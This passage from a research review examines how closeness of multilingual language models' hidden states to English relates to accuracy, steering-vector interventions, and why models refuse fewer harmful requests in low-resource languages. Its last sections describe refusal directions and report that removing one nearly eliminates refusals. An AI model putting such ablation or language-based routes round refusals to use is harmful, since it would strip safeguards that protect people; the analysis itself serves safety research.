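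Al Ali and colleagues interpret the main result as evidence that models translate through English unless a direct translation is easy. Another explanation is that closeness to English indicates how proficient a model is in each language. Translating well from Swahili into Thai requires proficiency in both, and measuring each language's closeness to English may capture that better than comparing Swahili with Thai directly, whether or not the model uses English as an intermediate step. The result for related languages rests on only 14 data points, a small number for choosing a measure and fitting its weights.

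### Examples in one language, questions in another

Closeness between two languages might also predict how well a model applies examples in one language to a question in the other. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran seven tests, with up to 18 languages per test, on six models of up to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four solved examples in a source language, followed by a question in a target language.

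Similarity between two languages in grammar, ancestry or sounds was rarely more than weakly related to accuracy. The CKA between their hidden states in the last layer predicted accuracy substantially better, although the strength of the relation varied by task and model. CKA ignores a fixed offset between the two sets of hidden states, so this result suggests that shared structure predicts accuracy better than position does.

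However, accuracy depends strongly on the target language. Models answer English questions well whatever language the examples are in, and well-resourced languages tend to have higher CKA with each other. The amount of training text could therefore produce the correlation here too. A stricter test would fix the target language and check whether the source languages closest to it provide the most useful examples.

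The same problem affects another of their findings, that languages in which models perform well make poor sources of examples. They gave each language a donor score, its average result as a source for all other languages, and a recipient score, its average result as a target. The two correlated at −0.93. But the donor score leaves out the language's own result as a target, which can create a negative correlation by itself. Suppose the source makes no difference and accuracy is always 90% in English, 80% in German and 40% in Telugu:

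| Language | Recipient score | Donor score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | (80 + 40)/2 = 60 |
| German | 80 | (90 + 40)/2 = 65 |
| Telugu | 40 | (90 + 80)/2 = 85 |

The correlation is exactly −1, although Telugu examples are no better than English ones. Philippy and colleagues also report that English was the worst source in about 16% of cases. With 7 to 18 languages per test, a random language would be worst in 6% to 14% of cases, so this is weak evidence that English examples are especially poor.

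### Right and wrong answers within a language

Item-level tests hold the total amount of training text in a language constant. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) took questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English and divided them by whether the model also answered them correctly in another language. The questions came from reading, story-completion and common-sense tests, each in up to seven languages.

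One of their measures uses stories with two possible endings, which gives two complete texts in English and two in French. A question counts as aligned if both pairs of translations have a higher cosine similarity than both mismatched pairs, such as the English story with the first ending and the French story with the second. If the four similarities were in random order, this would happen one time in six. A stricter version also requires the translations to be more similar to each other than the two texts in either language are. In Hindi, 92.9% of the story questions passed the first test at layer 14 and 64.9% passed the stricter one. A third measure is whether a passage is closer to its own translation than to any other passage.

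At the layer where alignment was highest, correctly answered questions were aligned more often than failed ones in 30 of 33 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant in 8 comparisons, where chance alone would produce one or two. The 33 comparisons are not independent, because the three measures use the same questions. Some of the groups were also small. In Italian, for example, the model failed 148 reading questions that it had answered correctly in English, and passed about 575. If half the questions were aligned, a difference would have to be at least about 7.6 percentage points to be significant.

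This is moderate evidence against a pure by-product view. But questions in the same language differ in word rarity, token count and translation quality. Any of these could make a question both poorly aligned and difficult. The relation may also differ between languages, as it did in Liu and colleagues' tests of mathematical reasoning.

Ravisankar and colleagues then tried to correct the wrong answers. One layer at a time, they copied a hidden state from the English version of a question into the model while it processed the same question in the other language. For Italian reading questions, copying the state of the second-to-last token at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of the errors. As a control, they copied a state from an unrelated English question whose correct answer had the same letter. The control corrected 41.2 percentage points fewer errors, so the corrections did not come from the answer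 letter alone.

They conclude that misalignment in the middle layers causes failures. The experiment shows that the English hidden state contains enough information to correct many answers, but that information may include the solution, since the model may already have identified the right option by the end of the prompt. A useful comparison would be to copy a state from a correctly answered Thai version of the question. If that worked as well as the English state, the correction would depend on a correct representation of the question rather than on closeness to English.

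### When training improves alignment but not accuracy

If closeness causes better performance, training that brings languages closer together should raise accuracy. Veitsman and colleagues tested this in XLM-R with 80,000 to 100,000 sentence pairs for each of four language pairs: German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh and Korean–Kazakh. They combined up to three training objectives. The first pulls a sentence and its translation together and pushes other sentences apart, the second does something similar for individual tokens, and the third is XLM-R's usual task of filling in masked tokens.

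They then trained the models on English examples of two tasks, tagging words by part of speech and classifying sentences by topic, and tested them in nine other languages. Task training changed the whole model in one version and only a final linear layer in the other. The table gives the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points, across the four language pairs.

| Objective | Tagging, whole model | Tagging, final layer only | Topics, whole model | Topics, final layer only |
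|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without alignment training | 72% | 63% | 88% | 72% |
| Masked tokens only | −2 to +2 | +6 to +10 | 0 to +1 | −4 to +2 |
| Token alignment only | −3 to +1 | −9 to +1 | −4 to −2 | −20 to −6 |
| Sentence alignment only | +1 to +2 | +1 to +4 | −1 to 0 | +10 to +15 |
| All three | 0 to +4 | −4 to −1 | −1 to +1 | +10 to +13 |

Training models to align sentences improved retrieval and slightly raised cosine similarity, but task accuracy hardly changed when training for the task could update the whole model. When training for tagging updated only a final layer, the largest gains came from training models to fill in masked tokens, a method with no explicit alignment objective. Veitsman and colleagues conclude that distance and retrieval scores do not reliably predict whether task performance will improve.

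The results also give some support for a relation. Token alignment alone sharply reduced retrieval and produced the largest losses in accuracy. Sentence alignment raised topic accuracy by at least 10 points when the rest of the model stayed fixed. But this gain may not come from closeness between languages, because pushing unrelated sentences apart can also make topics easier to separate within each language. The alignment training was also mild, raising cosine similarities by only about 0.01, and some had little room to rise.

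To explain the results, Veitsman and colleagues compared gradients, the directions in which each objective would change the model's weights. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the alignment loss and $g_t$ that of the task loss. A small alignment step of size $\eta$ changes the task loss by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_a\cdot g_t = -\eta\,\|g_a\|\,\|g_t\|\cos(g_a,g_t)$$

A positive cosine means that alignment helps the task, a negative cosine means that it harms the task, and a cosine of zero means that it has no immediate effect. For topic classification, the cosines ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 and were mostly positive. For tagging, most were between −0.10 and 0.10. This could explain why sentence alignment works better for topic classification than for tagging.

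However, nearly perpendicular gradients predict little change, not harm. In a model with 270 million weights, even unrelated gradients would be almost exactly perpendicular. The strongest conflict, a cosine of −0.78 for tagging after German–English training, came with a gain of one or two points in accuracy. The explanation is therefore plausible for the general difference between the tasks, but it does not account for individual results.

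### From encoders to generative models

XLM-R is an encoder, which represents text but does not generate it. Its final layer learns a decision boundary from English examples and applies it unchanged to other languages, so closeness to English should matter especially for this model. A generative model given both examples and questions in Swahili has no English boundary to reuse, but it must produce an answer. The lack of gains in XLM-R is therefore evidence against a simple causal link, but it does not show what happens in generative models.

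Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) provide a closer test in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They trained generative models from scratch on English and Arabic and inserted invented facts a known number of times in each language. They estimated how much training on a fact in one language helped the model recall it in the other, as a percentage of the benefit of training on it in the language of the question. The figure was 0.9% for a 360-million-parameter model. Adding a training objective that made the hidden states of matching passages more similar raised it only to 2.5%.

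They also trained models on two copies of English with separate tokens. The token vectors of the two copies developed similar structures, and a linear map could largely align them, but matching tokens were not close to each other. Knowledge learned in one copy did not carry over to the other, so the kind of structural similarity that CKA detects is not enough for facts to transfer.

When Gaber and colleagues forced matching tokens to share 20% of their vectors, the benefit was 8.6%, and when they raised the share to 50%, it was 82.7%. Shared position mattered a great deal, but most knowledge carried over even though half of each vector remained specific to one copy. The removable-mark view would predict this if the shared half carries the meaning and the other half identifies the language.

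Some results in generative models are more favourable to alignment training. *AlignX* (2025) reports that LLaMA-7B produced better non-English output after training that first aligned its representations and then taught it to follow instructions in several languages. Increasing the alignment data from 50,000 to 250,000 examples per language direction improved the output further. But additional parallel text also teaches a model vocabulary and translation, so the gain may not come from closeness.

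### Which measure to use

The evidence supports using closeness to estimate performance more than it supports any one explanation of the relation. The best choice depends on the task:

| Quantity to estimate | Measure | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy by language | Neuron-wise correlation or retrieval, with position-weighted averages | The layer with the highest score |
| Topic classification with English instructions | Retrieval, with the English one-word instruction for pooling | The layer with the highest score |
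| Accuracy by language on harder multiple-choice tests | Retrieval, with position-weighted averages | The average over all layers |
| Translation between unrelated languages | Closeness of each language to English | The layer with the highest score |
| Translation between closely related languages | Closeness of the two languages to each other | The layer with the highest score |
| Success on a single question | Retrieval, or the stricter test with answer options | Middle layers |

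Kargaran and colleagues tried both taking the highest-scoring layer and averaging across layers. Taking the highest-scoring layer overestimated performance in low-resource languages on their hardest test, while averaging underestimated it on the easiest. Neuron-wise correlation requires many sentences, so it cannot score a single question.

None of these measures is known to predict whether a model will answer in the right language. Philippy and colleagues found that correlations between CKA and this kind of error were all below 0.3. The obvious alternative for estimating performance in each language is the language's share of Common Crawl, which requires no access to hidden states. A closeness score is worth computing if it predicts performance better than that share does.

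## Does moving representations toward English help?

A correlation between closeness to English and accuracy does not show that one causes the other, because training text, script and tokenisation may affect both. An intervention holds these factors constant. The researcher runs the same model on the same questions, with and without a steering vector added to its hidden states, and checks whether the answers improve. If accuracy changes by more than chance would explain, the vector caused the change.

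The vector may work for reasons other than the shorter distance. Moving Swahili hidden states toward English can also make the model write in English, for example. A fixed vector also shortens only part of the distance. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the difference between the hidden states of a sentence and its English translation, and let $o$ be the language offset. Subtracting $\alpha o$ from every hidden state of the language gives

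$$\text{average of } \|\Delta(x)-\alpha o\|^2 = (1-\alpha)^2\|o\|^2 + \text{average of } \|\Delta(x)-o\|^2$$

The first term falls to zero at $\alpha=1$, where the language mean coincides with the English mean. The second term, the sentence-by-sentence mismatch, stays the same. If the weaker-processing view is right, accuracy should rise as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Under the other two views, accuracy should change little, although the output language may change.

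The vector is an average over many questions, so it can't contain the answer to a particular one, unlike the English hidden states that Ravisankar and colleagues copied between runs.

### Two vectors at two layers

Li and colleagues intervene twice each time the model produces a token. The first vector, $v$, is the offset toward English that they computed from answers to 100 mathematics problems. They add it to the last token's hidden state near layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and restore the original length:

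$$\hat h = h + \alpha_1 v, \qquad \tilde h = \hat h\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|\hat h\|}$$

Sterz and colleagues suggest that keeping the length constant may stop the output from breaking down.

Li and colleagues add the second vector near layer 23 to return the output to the language of the question. They compute it by taking the hidden state at the end of an instruction to answer in that language and subtracting the hidden state at the end of an instruction to answer in English. Their density plot illustrates the move toward English and back, but only the test scores can show whether it helps.

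The tests covered three text models and three vision-language models, which also accept images, on four sets of problems in eight languages. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.48 percentage points, and by 7.54 points in Thai and Swahili. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems per language. The last column shows the results with the first vector reversed.

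| Language | No vector | First vector only | Both vectors | Reversed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 78.4 | 83.2 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| Japanese | 65.2 | 73.7 | 71.2 | 68.8 |
| Spanish | 81.2 | 82.3 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Russian | 82.0 | 85.2 | 84.7 | 83.6 |
| French | 77.2 | 80.1 | 79.2 | 77.2 |
| German | 74.8 | – | 78.4 | 77.2 |
| Thai | 71.6 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Swahili | 12.4 | 19.2 | 17.2 | 19.2 |
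| Answers in the question's language | 84.7 | 26.2 | 92.7 | – |

Li and colleagues built the first vector from 100 MGSM problems, and the scores suggest that they tested on all 250, including those 100. They also compared vector strengths on MGSM and don't mention separate validation problems. Both choices could inflate the MGSM gains. In German, the two vectors together raised MGSM accuracy by 3.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 4.0 in Llama-3.1-8B. On MSVAMP, another set of word problems, the gains were 1.0 and 1.3 points.

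### Answers that switch to English

With the first vector alone, accuracy rises in every language tested, but the share of answers in the question's language falls from 84.7% to 26.2%. This drop is expected because vectors of this kind are good at controlling the output language. In *CLaS-Bench*, they scored above 90% at this in 19 of 32 languages. Accuracy may rise only because Qwen2.5-7B does better at mathematics when it writes its reasoning in English, in which case the distance at layer 20 need not matter.

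The results with both vectors are better evidence. In Thai, the first vector raised accuracy from 71.6% to 75.2%, but only 7.9% of the answers were in Thai. Adding the second vector at three quarters of its strength raised that share to 99.2%, and accuracy was still 74.8%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on answering in English. However, the gain is sensitive to the second vector's strength. At full strength, the share of Thai answers rose by only another 0.2 points, while accuracy fell to 72.1%.

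Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem, because the answer is a letter. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, computed vectors from 50 parallel questions and added them to the hidden states of the prompt's last token. In the smallest Gemma 2 model (2 billion parameters), moving hidden states toward English raised accuracy and made the model's answers match its English answers more often.

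If a small model tends to choose the letter A in Swahili but not in English, the average difference between the two languages will include that bias. Adding the vector would correct the bias without improving the model's understanding of the question. Repeating the test with the options in a different order would show how much this bias affects the results.

### Pushing hidden states away from English

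Li and colleagues also added the first vector with its sign reversed, in early layers where they believe the model is still encoding the question. This moves hidden states away from English, yet the average score across the eight languages rose by 3.0 points, almost the same as the 3.2 points gained by moving toward English and back. Chinese rose from 78.4% to 83.2%, Thai from 71.6% to 76.4% and Swahili from 12.4% to 19.2%. They report an improvement in all languages, but Spanish and French did not change.

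In the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the reversed vector lowered scores in all eight languages on a set of questions about images, by an average of 3.9 points. The usual pair of vectors raised them by 5.7 points.

Li and colleagues explain the text model's gains by arguing that a bias toward English in the early layers distorts the meaning of non-English questions. They suggest that the vision-language model behaves differently because it learned to connect images with text mainly in English. On this account, closeness to English is harmful in early layers and helpful in later ones, at least for text. That is possible, but it means giving up the general claim that being closer to English is better. The explanation for the vision-language model is also hard to assess, because that test used different problems as well as a different model. Running the vision-language model on MGSM would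 separate the effect of the model from that of the problems.

Lim and colleagues got the opposite result when they reversed their vector. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, moving hidden states away from English at layers 6 and 10 of 26 clearly lowered accuracy. Li and colleagues do not name the layer for their reversed test, so the two results may come from different depths. Adding the vector in both directions at both depths in one model would test this directly. Li and colleagues found that the vector toward English worked best near layer 20, but they do not report results for the reversed vector at that layer. If their account is right, the reversed vector should lower accuracy there.

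Chance may also explain some of the gains. A three-point gain on MGSM is seven or eight problems per language. Li and colleagues generated answers with some randomness, so two runs would differ even without any vector, and they report no margins of error.

### Random vectors and vectors for other languages

The obvious control is to add a random vector of the same length as the offset. This moves the hidden states just as far but not closer to English, because in thousands of dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to the offset. Li and colleagues do not report this control.

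Kirtane and Huang (2026) ran a related experiment in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked examples in English followed by a question in another language. They then added vectors pointing from English toward the question's language, usually to the examples. For each type of vector, they tried 96 combinations of layer, strength and position on separate questions, and used no vector if none helped. The table shows average accuracy over 12 languages in MGSM.

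| Vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0 |
| Toward the question's language | 65.9 |
| Toward the language most similar to it | 63.6 |
| Toward the language least similar to it | 62.1 |
| Random, same length | 62.4 |

Random vectors produced 1.4 of the 4.9 points. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they produced 2.0 of 2.9 points, though Kirtane and Huang did not match the random vectors' length there. A good part of a small improvement can therefore come from searching many settings or from the disturbance itself. Without a random control, it is impossible to know how much of the 3-point gains in Qwen2.5-7B came from these causes.

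The rest of the gain on MGSM did depend on the vector's direction, which was away from English. Moving the English examples toward the question's language helped, perhaps because the examples then matched the question better. Kirtane and Huang also tried adding the vector only to the question, which moves it farther from English. Average accuracy with this change was 63.9%, still above the 61.0% without a vector.

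Accuracy also depends on how the vector is computed. Averaging over all tokens gave the 65.9% in the table, while using last tokens, as Li and colleagues do, lowered accuracy to 59.9%. Random controls also need repeating in each model. Random vectors had little effect on Qwen 3.5-2B in Srivastav's experiments but partly changed the output language in the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B.

Another control is to steer toward a language other than English. Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025) did this with MGSM in *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*. For Llama 2 7B, average accuracy in Russian, Japanese and Chinese was 17.5% without steering and 21.9% with vectors toward English. With vectors toward French, Spanish or German it was between 20.4% and 20.7%, so about 70% of the gain did not require English. For Aya 23 8B, vectors toward English raised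 the average from 29.2% to 36.3%, while the other vectors left it at 29.2%. Those other vectors also left the score in each language almost unchanged, so they may have been too weak to have any effect.

The same study also found that the vectors reduced accuracy on English questions, from 32.0% to between 24.8% and 31.6% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to between 34.4% and 42.0% in Aya 23. This favours the weaker-processing view, because vectors that helped with reasoning in general should have improved English answers too.

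### Does the best push land on English?

If distance is what matters, the most effective vector should move the language mean exactly onto the English mean. Li and colleagues tried several strengths of their first vector:

| Strength $\alpha_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 78.4 | 80.5 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Japanese | 65.2 | 68.3 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 70.8 |
| Thai | 71.6 | 73.1 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

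Strengths of 0.75 and 1.25 leave the language mean equally far from the English mean, on opposite sides of it, if we ignore the small effect of restoring the length. The scores at these two strengths are almost equal, and the peak lies between them. This is the paper's strongest evidence that distance plays a role. However, the paper mentions normalising the vectors but doesn't explain how, so a strength of 1 may not correspond to the full offset. Most answers at that strength were also no longer in the question's language.

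In the smallest Gemma 2 model, by contrast, Lim and colleagues found the highest accuracy when they shifted representations by two to three times the average difference. Shifting by twice the difference leaves the language mean as far from English as it was originally, but on the other side, and shifting by three times leaves it twice as far away. Minimising the distance therefore did not give the best result. Because Lim and colleagues changed only one token in one layer, a larger shift may have been necessary to influence the later layers, which also draw on the unchanged tokens. Measuring the distance in those later layers would test this.

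Mahmoud and colleagues compared two ways of training a vector. The first minimises the squared distance between a text's hidden state and that of its English translation. If training runs to completion, the vector becomes the average difference between the two states. The second, BiPO, makes English responses more probable and responses in the original language less probable, without using distance. The table gives averages over five tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, calculated from the published scores.

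| Model | No vector | Trained to reduce distance | Trained on responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 35.2 | 38.6 | 40.6 |
| Aya 23 8B | 51.3 | 52.6 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.8 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 43.4 | 43.5 | 47.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 57.1 | 59.2 | 59.2 |

Training on responses worked better in four models and equally well in the fifth. But this training explicitly rewards English responses, and the paper reports the answers' accuracy but not their language. In one of the paper's examples, the model answers a Portuguese exam question in Portuguese without the vector and in English with it.

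The experiment may not have tested the distance-reducing vector fairly. The vector's reported learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is $10^{-8}$. At that rate, a vector that starts at zero would hardly move in the 3 to 12 passes through the data that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. Unless the reported rate is a misprint, a shorter distance can't explain the gains in that column.

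### Halving the distance to Hindi

A matrix can reduce the sentence-by-sentence mismatch as well as the offset. Sun and Moens (2026), in *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion*, used 500 sentence pairs per language to find the matrix that best converts hidden states into those of the English translations. They averaged the matrices over languages, leaving out up to two outliers, and applied the result $\bar W$ to the last token in every layer:

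$$h' = h + \alpha(\bar W - I)h$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the distance between the English and Hindi means from 5.45 to 2.53. Across four models, the average score on eight tests rose from 48.9 to 51.8, and scores improved in 27 of 32 combinations of model and test. The largest average gain, 5.1 points on the pronoun test XWinograd, came almost entirely from Mistral 7B, whose score rose from 47.4 to 67.5. The other three models' scores changed by less than half a point.

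The shorter distance may be partly an artefact. With 500 sentence pairs and 3,584 dimensions, many matrices fit the training pairs perfectly. The standard least-squares solution removes any part of a new hidden state that lies outside the directions covered by the 500 training sentences. If Sun and Moens applied the matrix to both languages before measuring, English and Hindi could have moved closer just because all the vectors shrank. Measuring the distance between unrelated English sentences before and after applying the matrix would show whether this happened.

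The link between distance and accuracy is also weak. Sun and Moens tried negative strengths, which reverse the correction toward English. XCOPA tests whether a model can pick the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The two translation tests are scored with BLEU.

| Test | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.1 | No change | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 55.5 | 55.6 | 55.2 | 53.2 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 54.5 |
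| XNLI | 52.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 56.1 | 56.7 | 53.4 | 53.2 |
| WMT23 translation | 32.4 | 33.7 | 40.5 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 42.2 | 38.6 |
| FLORES translation | 28.5 | 37.8 | 38.6 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 | 37.9 |

Only the results on WMT23, which tests translation into English, clearly favour moving toward English. On XCOPA, moving in either direction helped at every strength, and moving away from English helped slightly more. Three of the four models scored about 50 on this two-choice test without any change, so they were probably close to guessing, and disrupting a preference for one answer letter could have been enough to raise the score. On the other three tests, moving toward English at full strength gave lower scores than making no change.

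For their main results, Sun and Moens used validation questions to choose the best strength between −1 and 1 for each combination of model and test. They do not list the chosen values, so some of the reported gains may come from negative strengths, which move hidden states away from English.

### Smaller effects in larger models

Lim and colleagues compared three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Steering toward English helped the small models most, especially in Latin-script languages where their accuracy was low. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, steering could make answers agree more with the English ones while lowering accuracy on two of the three tests.

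They tentatively suggest that larger models may have little room to improve, or that their hidden states may be organised in ways that a single added vector can't correct. The first possibility does not explain why accuracy would fall.

Their logit-lens measurements suggest another reason. In the middle layers of the smaller models, the English wording of the answer options was more probable than the wording in the question's language. In Gemma 2 27B, the wording in the question's language was more probable from layer 22 onward. The larger model therefore stays farther from English by this measure, yet it is more accurate. If it processes other languages well in their own regions of representation space, moving their hidden states toward English could do harm. On the knowledge test mMMLU, the more a model favored a language's own wording, the less its answers in that language agreed with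 its answers in other languages. The correlation was −0.9 in the smallest Gemma 2 model but only −0.4 in the largest, which is not statistically significant for 15 languages.

Other attempts to change the geometry of mid-sized models also had little effect on accuracy. For example, Yamamoto and colleagues shifted representations toward English, and Meyer and Buys penalized high similarity during training. The largest model in these steering studies has 32 billion parameters, so the benefit for much larger models is unknown.

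## Do unsafe answers in low-resource languages come from distance?

Language models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured the gap in three models, using the same requests translated into 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They also refused more harmless requests in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones (about 10% compared with about 1%), so their refusals had become less selective rather than simply stopping.

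Researchers have proposed two explanations for unsafe answers in low-resource languages. The first is that the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests overlap so much that the model has little basis for treating them differently. The second is that the two groups remain separate but shift, so harmful requests no longer reach the threshold that triggers a refusal. Overlap calls for new training, whereas a shift may need only an adjusted threshold.

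### Harmfulness directions, scores and AUC

To find a harmfulness direction, Aziz and colleagues take the hidden state of each request's last token at one layer. They average these states over harmful requests ($\mu_H$) and over harmless ones ($\mu_N$), and rescale the difference to length 1. A request's harmfulness score is its position along that direction:

$$v = \frac{\mu_H-\mu_N}{\|\mu_H-\mu_N\|}, \qquad s(x) = v\cdot h(x)$$

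AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 1 if every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 if the scores carry no information. Adding the same number to every score leaves AUC unchanged.

Suppose that the scores in each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that a model refuses any request scoring above 2. Two imaginary languages differ from English in different ways:

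| | English | Shifted language | Overlapping language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of harmless requests | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Mean score of harmful requests | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful requests refused at the best threshold | 98% | 98% | 84% |
| Harmless requests refused at the best threshold | 2% | 2% | 16% |

In both imaginary languages, harmful requests lie 2 units from the harmful English ones on average, and the model refuses half of them. This distance therefore cannot distinguish a shift from an overlap. The two languages differ in their harmless requests, which move along with the harmful ones only in the shifted language. Lowering the threshold to 0 in the shifted language makes the model refuse every harmful request and no harmless ones. In the overlapping language, even the best threshold lets some harmful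 requests through and blocks some harmless ones.

A uniform shift is the part of the language offset that lies along $v$. If the offset is $o$, the harmfulness scores move by $v\cdot o$ on average. A language can therefore lie far from English without any change in its scores, if its offset is at right angles to $v$.

### Evidence for overlap

Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, compared models before and after safety training. For each of four languages, they took 2,500 toxic and 2,500 non-toxic sentences and reduced the final-layer hidden states to ten principal components. They then measured the Bhattacharyya distance between the two groups, which is 0 for identical distributions. The table gives this distance before and after training for five of their models.

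| Model | English | Hindi | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.04 → 2.59 | 0.18 → 0.67 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.004 → 0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 → 0.84 | 0.03 → 0.17 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.021 → 0.023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.96 | 0.54 → 0.37 | 0.13 → 0.21 | 0.003 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.17 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.15 | 0.05 → 0.20 | 0.006 → 0.018 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.21 → 1.16 | 1.24 → 0.39 | 0.11 → 0.23 | 0.005 → 0.075 |

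Safety training separated the English groups most. In Hindi, the separation shrank in four of the six models with a version from before safety training. If the groups formed bell curves of equal width, Llama 3.1's final distances would correspond to an AUC of 0.98 in English and 0.60 in Chinese.

The change within a language is more informative than a comparison between languages, because the sentences differ. Before safety training, for example, Llama 3.1 separated the Hindi sentences much better than the English ones, perhaps because they were easier to tell apart. The final distances also predict refusal poorly. They are far smaller for Chinese than for Hindi, yet Aziz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 refused 82% of harmful requests in Chinese and 67% in Hindi. None of the four languages is low-resource, so the study provides only indirect evidence about such languages.

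In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed a "refusal direction" for each of 14 languages by subtracting a model's mean hidden state on harmless requests from its mean on harmful ones. These directions were roughly parallel across languages, and adding the English one to the hidden states made models refuse more often in other languages too. However, they built the directions only from harmful requests that the model already leaned toward refusing, which may make the languages look more alike than they are.

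They attribute unsafe answers outside English to weaker separation, which they measured with the silhouette score. If a request lies at an average distance $a$ from the others in its own group and $b$ from those in the other group, its score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The table compares the average score with the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Silhouette: English | German | Yoruba | Answered: English | German | Yoruba |
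|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 1.9% | 3.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 9.6% | 13.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 56.6% |

In every model, harmful and harmless requests are most clearly separated in English. Yoruba scores higher than German in Llama and Qwen, although both models answer far more harmful requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact cluster, which raises the score even though they are poorly separated from the harmless ones.

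A low silhouette score doesn't prove that groups overlap, either. In the idealised model with 3,584 independent dimensions, if the harmful and harmless means lie 4.65 units apart, two requests from the same group are about 84.7 units apart and two from different groups about 84.8. The silhouette score is therefore only 0.0015, even though the AUC along the line between the two means is above 0.999. This helps explain how Wang and colleagues found weak separation while Aziz and colleagues found usable separation in the same three models, with requests from the same collection.

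*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found a closer match between silhouette scores and behaviour in Qwen2.5 14B. The score fell from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian and to between 0.05 and 0.09 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 4.9% in English to 24.7% in Belarusian and to between 61.5% and 92.0% in the other three languages. The pattern covers only five languages in one model, and Ivanova could not fully check the machine translations.

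The choice of layer may exaggerate the loss of separation. Ivanova measured the silhouette scores at layer 30, which worked best for English. At that layer, the difference between harmful and harmless Bashkir requests was at right angles to the English difference. The Bashkir and English differences matched best around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik and English differences around layers 20 to 25. A language can therefore appear to lack a harmfulness signal that is present at another layer.

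*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* measures how much of the English difference survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. If $r_{en}$ is the mean hidden state of unsafe English requests minus that of safe ones, and $r_L$ is the same difference in language $L$, the share retained is

$$\frac{r_{en}\cdot r_L}{r_{en}\cdot r_{en}}$$

A uniform shift moves a language's safe and unsafe requests equally, so it cancels out in $r_L$. A low share therefore means that separation along the English direction has been lost. At layer 16 of models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, the share was below 10% in 11 of 12 cases with literal translations. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

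Six of the twelve shares were negative, meaning unsafe requests scored lower than safe ones on average. The share for Amharic in Llama, for example, was −7.4%. This is hard to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' finding of AUCs far above 0.5 for Amharic in their Llama model. The two studies used different requests and layers, and Aziz and colleagues got their direction by averaging over ten high-resource languages instead of using English alone. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* also warns that the way tokenizers break up Amharic may distort its hidden states.

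*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (2026) finds that models' representations of harmful and harmless requests are less separated in low-resource languages than in English. This shortfall, which the paper calls the margin gap, correlates strongly with how often models give unsafe answers. The paper uses each example's margin gap as a training signal for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. After training, the rate of unsafe answers in low-resource languages was close to zero.

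The result shows that changing this geometry can go along with much better refusals, but it doesn't establish that overlap caused the unsafe answers. Training that pushes harmful requests away from harmless ones also raises the harmful requests' harmfulness scores, so it could improve refusals in a language where those scores had shifted as well as in one where harmful and harmless requests overlapped.

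### Evidence for a shift

Aziz and colleagues computed $v$ from ten high-resource languages and applied it unchanged to the other languages. They used the layer where removing $v$ from the hidden states reduced refusals most. In high-resource languages, removing $v$ almost eliminated Qwen's refusals of harmful requests and left Gemma and Llama refusing fewer than 15% of them, so the direction influences whether the models refuse.

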